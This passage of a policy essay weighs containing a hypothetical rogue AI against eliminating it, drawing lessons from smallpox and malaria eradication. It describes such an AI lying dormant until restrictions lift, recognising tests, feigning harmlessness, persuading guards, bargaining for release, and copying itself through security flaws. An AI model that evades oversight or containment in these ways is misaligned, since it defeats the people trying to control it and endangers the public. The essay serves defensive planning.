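A country could refuse to destroy a rogue AI because it doubted that the AI was dangerous, or because it distrusted the government asking, much as leaders in Kano distrusted the polio vaccine.

A government might shelter a capable rogue AI in the hope of using it against rivals, whereas no government gained an advantage from having malaria. A company might resist destroying a model because the same weights ran its main product. Elimination could therefore be harder to agree on than polio eradication, where the last governments with cases at least wanted to protect their own children.

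Gruetzemacher writes that no single nation could manage a widely distributed incident without either cooperation or violations of other countries' sovereignty. That applies to serious containment too, but containment can still work if some countries refuse to cooperate, whereas a single refusal would defeat elimination. If one country sheltered the AI, others could filter traffic from that country and protect their own power stations, though this protection would be incomplete.

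Fewer parties might need to agree if the AI depended on advanced chips, since few companies make them or run very large data centres. More parties would need to agree with each country that built its own chips or data centres.

### Proving that the last copy is gone

WHO's two-year rule for smallpox relied on the fact that the virus would have needed roughly 50 rounds of infection to survive that long. Even if health workers had only a 10 percent chance of noticing each case, the chance of missing 50 in a row would have been about 0.5 percent.

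A rogue AI might not have to do anything during those two years. Suppose there is an even chance that a copy survives a thorough search, and that a surviving copy has a 10 percent chance each year of revealing itself. The chance that one survives is still about 45 percent after two quiet years and about 26 percent after ten. If the copy stays inactive until people lift their restrictions, the quiet years provide no information and the chance remains 50 percent.

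People could look for better evidence that the AI was gone than a lack of activity. They could keep an inventory of every machine able to run it, so that they would know when they had checked them all. They could also restore the network in one isolated region and watch for activity there before reopening others. A dormant copy that reacted to signs of loosened controls might then become active where it could do limited harm, unless it recognised the test.

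Officials would probably want a numerical standard for ending the restrictions. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators need measurable thresholds even to decide when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. The malaria campaign's thresholds for ending spraying show the danger of relying on such figures without checking how they were produced.

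### How long society could bear the measures

People can live with closer monitoring of data centres for decades, but they could not live for long without electricity, and few countries would keep their networks disconnected for years. Gruetzemacher points out that containment measures do more damage the longer it takes to remove the threat, so a search for the last copy of the AI that is tolerable for a month may be impossible to sustain for five years.

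Moderate measures can also lapse, as malaria control often did once the disease became rare. If a contained AI caused no trouble, governments would have the same reason to spend less on containment each year.

Measures that people want for other reasons would probably last longer. Screened houses keep malaria from returning even where no one thinks about malaria. For AI, the closest equivalent is good computer security. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the main defences against misuse and misalignment should be outside the AI model. It recommends protecting critical infrastructure and improving systems that detect attacks. Banks and power companies need those defences against human criminals anyway, so they would have a reason to keep paying for them in years when the rogue AI showed no sign of activity.

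### The risk of containing an AI indefinitely

If containment has a probability p of failing each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. With a risk of 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is about 64 percent.

The result depends heavily on whether the yearly risk changes:

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of failure within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
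|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| Starts at 2% and falls by a tenth of its value each year | 12% | 17% | 18% |
| Starts at 2% and rises by a twentieth of its value each year | 22% | 62% | 99% |

If defences improve steadily, the later years add almost nothing to the total risk, which never exceeds about 18 percent in this example, however long containment lasts. If the AI improves faster than its guards do, the yearly risk reaches about 22 percent in the fiftieth year, and failure becomes almost certain.

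Indefinite containment is therefore a reasonable policy only if people expect the yearly risk to be extremely small or to keep falling. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would have to be about 0.2 percent or less to keep the 50-year risk below 10 percent.

Nobody can estimate these rates yet, and there are reasons to expect some changes that favour the defenders and others that favour the AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay emphasises that defenders can use AI too, for example to find weaknesses in their own software before an attacker does. They can also use their inside access to examine the systems they guard. But computing will probably become cheaper, and a copy that escaped in 20 years' time could use whatever more powerful models and robots existed by then. A contained AI could therefore become more dangerous without improving itself.

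Some breakouts could be contained before they became disasters. Jamaica and Trinidad had malaria outbreaks after elimination without a lasting resurgence. If responders stopped nine out of ten AI breakouts while they were small, a 2 percent yearly risk of a breakout would mean roughly a 10 percent chance of a serious one in 50 years. A fast or persuasive AI might leave less time to react, so the quality of the response matters about as much as the chance of a breakout.

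### The case for elimination

The best argument for elimination is that destroying every copy ends the danger from that system. Containment has to succeed every year, under governments that may remember little about the original disaster, so its risk of failure accumulates.

Elimination may also take little more effort than serious containment if there are few copies. A government that has already shut down the only three data centres where an AI is running gains almost nothing by leaving the weights on their disks. Barrett and Hoel's argument against permanent high vaccination applies here too.

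Eradicating a rogue AI would save less than eradicating smallpox did, because the cost of guarding against return, which the decision rule takes into account, would remain high. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox because no other virus was likely to take variola's place. If one company trained a rogue AI by accident, another could train a second one with the same faults, so governments would have to keep watching for new systems after destroying every copy of the old one.

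### The case for containment

When a rogue AI has already spread widely, containing it does less collateral damage than trying to eradicate it. Destroying the last copies might mean wiping or replacing millions of devices, most of them harmless, and perhaps shutting down systems that hospitals need. Officials who accept that some copies will survive can protect the most important systems and leave the rest running.

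Controlling a rogue AI would also give people time to study how it escaped and what it depends on, whereas a rushed attempt to eliminate it would rely on guesses.

Finally, containment does not depend on proving that the AI is gone. People who assume that a copy survives will keep their defences whether or not one does. This would use resources every year and might turn out to be unnecessary, but lifting all restrictions in the mistaken belief that every copy had been destroyed could do far more harm, because the surviving copy would face no defences.

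In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry expects something like permanent containment if AI systems ever begin to reproduce in the wild, with a continuing arms race that neither side wins for good. His main example is malicious software, which has been in such a race with its defenders for decades without causing a true catastrophe. The example is less reassuring about an AI that has just caused a disaster than about ordinary malware, because that AI would already have done something no computer virus has.

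### Containing first and eliminating later

People can contain a rogue AI first and eliminate it later, as in Gruetzemacher's two-step plan, which combines the speed of containment with the permanence of elimination. Containment can also make copies easier to find, since copies that cannot communicate cannot warn one another or move to new machines.

Waiting to eliminate an AI is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of success by more than the risk it adds. Suppose an immediate attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, ten years of preparation would raise this to 90 percent, and a failed attempt lets the AI loose. If containment has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, waiting ten years and then attempting elimination fails about 26 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an immediate attempt. If the yearly risk is 10 percent, waiting fails about 69 percent of the time.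 Waiting is better if the yearly risk is below about 5.7 percent.

The World Health Assembly took a similar position in 1969, when it accepted malaria control as a step towards eradication. That was sensible because nobody had a method that could end transmission in the savanna. But many countries then neglected control as well.

In some countries, malaria control was a step towards elimination, though it took decades. Sri Lanka has eliminated the disease, and parts of the Mekong region are close to doing so.

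If governments planned to contain a rogue AI first and eliminate it later, they would need to guard against the kind of neglect that malaria control suffered after 1969. They could agree at the start on who pays for containment, who does research on elimination, and what evidence would justify attempting it. The Assembly turned to control after eradication had publicly failed, when its main donors were already losing confidence. Governments that presented containment as the first stage of a plan would have less reason to treat it as a defeat.

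They should also lift the restrictions gradually after an attempt at elimination. Gruetzemacher suggests that computers first restart in a "safe mode" so that technicians can examine them before normal work resumes. The consolidation phase of the malaria programmes served a similar purpose. Sri Lanka's experience suggests being ready to restore the old defences within days during this phase, because the first signs of failure may look trivial.

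### Is disease a misleading comparison?

David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between biological and AI risks are more compelling than the similarities. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and have evolved defences over a very long time. An AI could attack computers, power grids, markets, political systems and bodies, and people understand few of these well enough to defend them reliably.

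Manheim also points out that health services have long experience with epidemics, and that doctors know which diseases they must report and to whom. When he wrote his essay, AI had no comparable body to receive reports and no agreed standards for responding to them.

One reader replied that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are similar overall, and that the quality of an analogy depends on whether they are alike in the respect it relies on. Manheim accepts part of this. He agrees that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against a growing threat, but he rejects broad claims, such as that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. In his experience, people who use the analogy often ignore the differences.

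His objections are strong reasons not to copy the methods of either campaign. With so many possible targets, containing an AI would require much more than one measure applied to every house. But his argument about institutions mainly shows how much work remains. The smallpox campaign also had no worldwide system of weekly reports until its staff built one. The arithmetic of containment is also the same for an escaped program as for an escaped virus.

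### An opponent that plans and bargains

Unlike a malaria parasite, a rogue AI might learn that officials planned to lift restrictions after five quiet years, and stay quiet until then. It could pretend to be harmless, persuade some of its guards to help, or offer a government or company something valuable in return for its release, such as money or military help.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply in part that organisms can manipulate others without intelligence. Their example, as reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is the rabies virus, which is simple but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Boudry also accepts that blind evolution can produce something that works like deception without intention behind it.

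That makes the difference smaller, but rabies uses the same trick on every animal, whereas an AI could invent a new one for each guard. An AI's ability to plan therefore makes several of the seven conditions harder to meet, above all detection and proof of absence. It also makes fixed end dates more dangerous than they were in the malaria campaign. WHO's deadlines disappointed its donors but did not help the mosquitoes, whereas an AI could plan around a deadline.

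An opponent that plans may also respond to threats. Gruetzemacher thinks credible preparations could deter a hostile AI by making a takeover less certain to succeed. He adds that an AI that expected people to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. It would therefore be unwise to rely on deterrence.

### Would AI systems evolve resistance at all?

Boudry doubts that AI systems are close to evolving in dangerous ways. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he compares today's systems with domestic animals. Companies and customers choose which systems to copy, and they mostly prefer obedient ones. Chess computers have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control, so he sees no reason why greater intelligence alone would create a drive to dominate.

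Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people test a complex system by observing its behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution did not cause this copying, but think the copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

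The two sides disagree mostly about how near the danger is. Boudry's argument from domestication is less relevant after a disaster, because a rogue AI is by definition outside any breeder's control. He largely agrees with Müller and colleagues about that situation. He expects that some AI systems will eventually reproduce without human supervision, and that attempts to eradicate them will favour those best at evading eradication. He disagrees with them about the consequences, because he thinks that defenders would adapt too and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

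Boudry's last point is only partly reassuring. He notes that humans are an exception to the pattern, because our ancestors wiped out several large animal species. He answers that rogue AIs would have to compete with well-behaved ones that work for people. That is plausible if the well-behaved systems are at least as capable and people can tell them apart from the rogue ones.

### Faster spread and few precedents

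Software copies itself much faster than any infection spreads. If each smallpox case led to two others every two weeks, one case would lead to about a million new cases after 40 weeks. A program that doubled every hour would reach about a million copies in 20 hours, if it had enough computers to run on.

Shortages of suitable hardware would slow the spread of a large model, but small agents might approach that speed for a while. Foege had weeks to stop his first outbreak in Nigeria, but an AI response team might have a few hours or less. Responders would therefore have to prepare their measures in advance and automate some of them.

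Another objection is that two campaigns are a very small sample. Adding hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, polio, Guinea worm and rinderpest helps a little, but nobody can calculate the chance of eliminating a rogue AI from eight campaigns against living things. The sample is not random either, since health officials usually chose diseases they thought they could eradicate.

The campaigns are more useful as evidence about mechanisms. People can examine whether hidden carriers restarted malaria transmission in Sri Lanka, then consider whether stored copies of a rogue AI could restart its spread. The answer depends on facts about the AI, not on how often eradication has succeeded. The 75 malaria resurgences are also much stronger evidence for some patterns than two cases could be, particularly that programmes tend to weaken when they seem to have won.

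### The lessons that survive

The lessons that apply best to a rogue AI are about the people running a campaign, because they would behave much the same way whatever they were fighting. They will be tempted to trust unchecked figures and will find it hard to keep paying for protection against something they no longer see. A response to a rogue AI would need independent inspectors from the beginning and a budget that does not shrink when incidents become rare.

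The lessons about resistance also apply fairly well to a rogue AI, since selection requires only that copies differ and that a measure removes some of them more easily than others. They are reasons to act early and to use several measures together. Their importance would depend on how much the AI's copies vary, which people could investigate during an incident.

The campaigns' specific methods apply poorly to a rogue AI. Ring vaccination depended on slow spread, patients who could name their contacts, and a visible rash. Applying WHO's two-year rule to stored software would set a date for lifting restrictions but give very little reason to believe that the software was gone.
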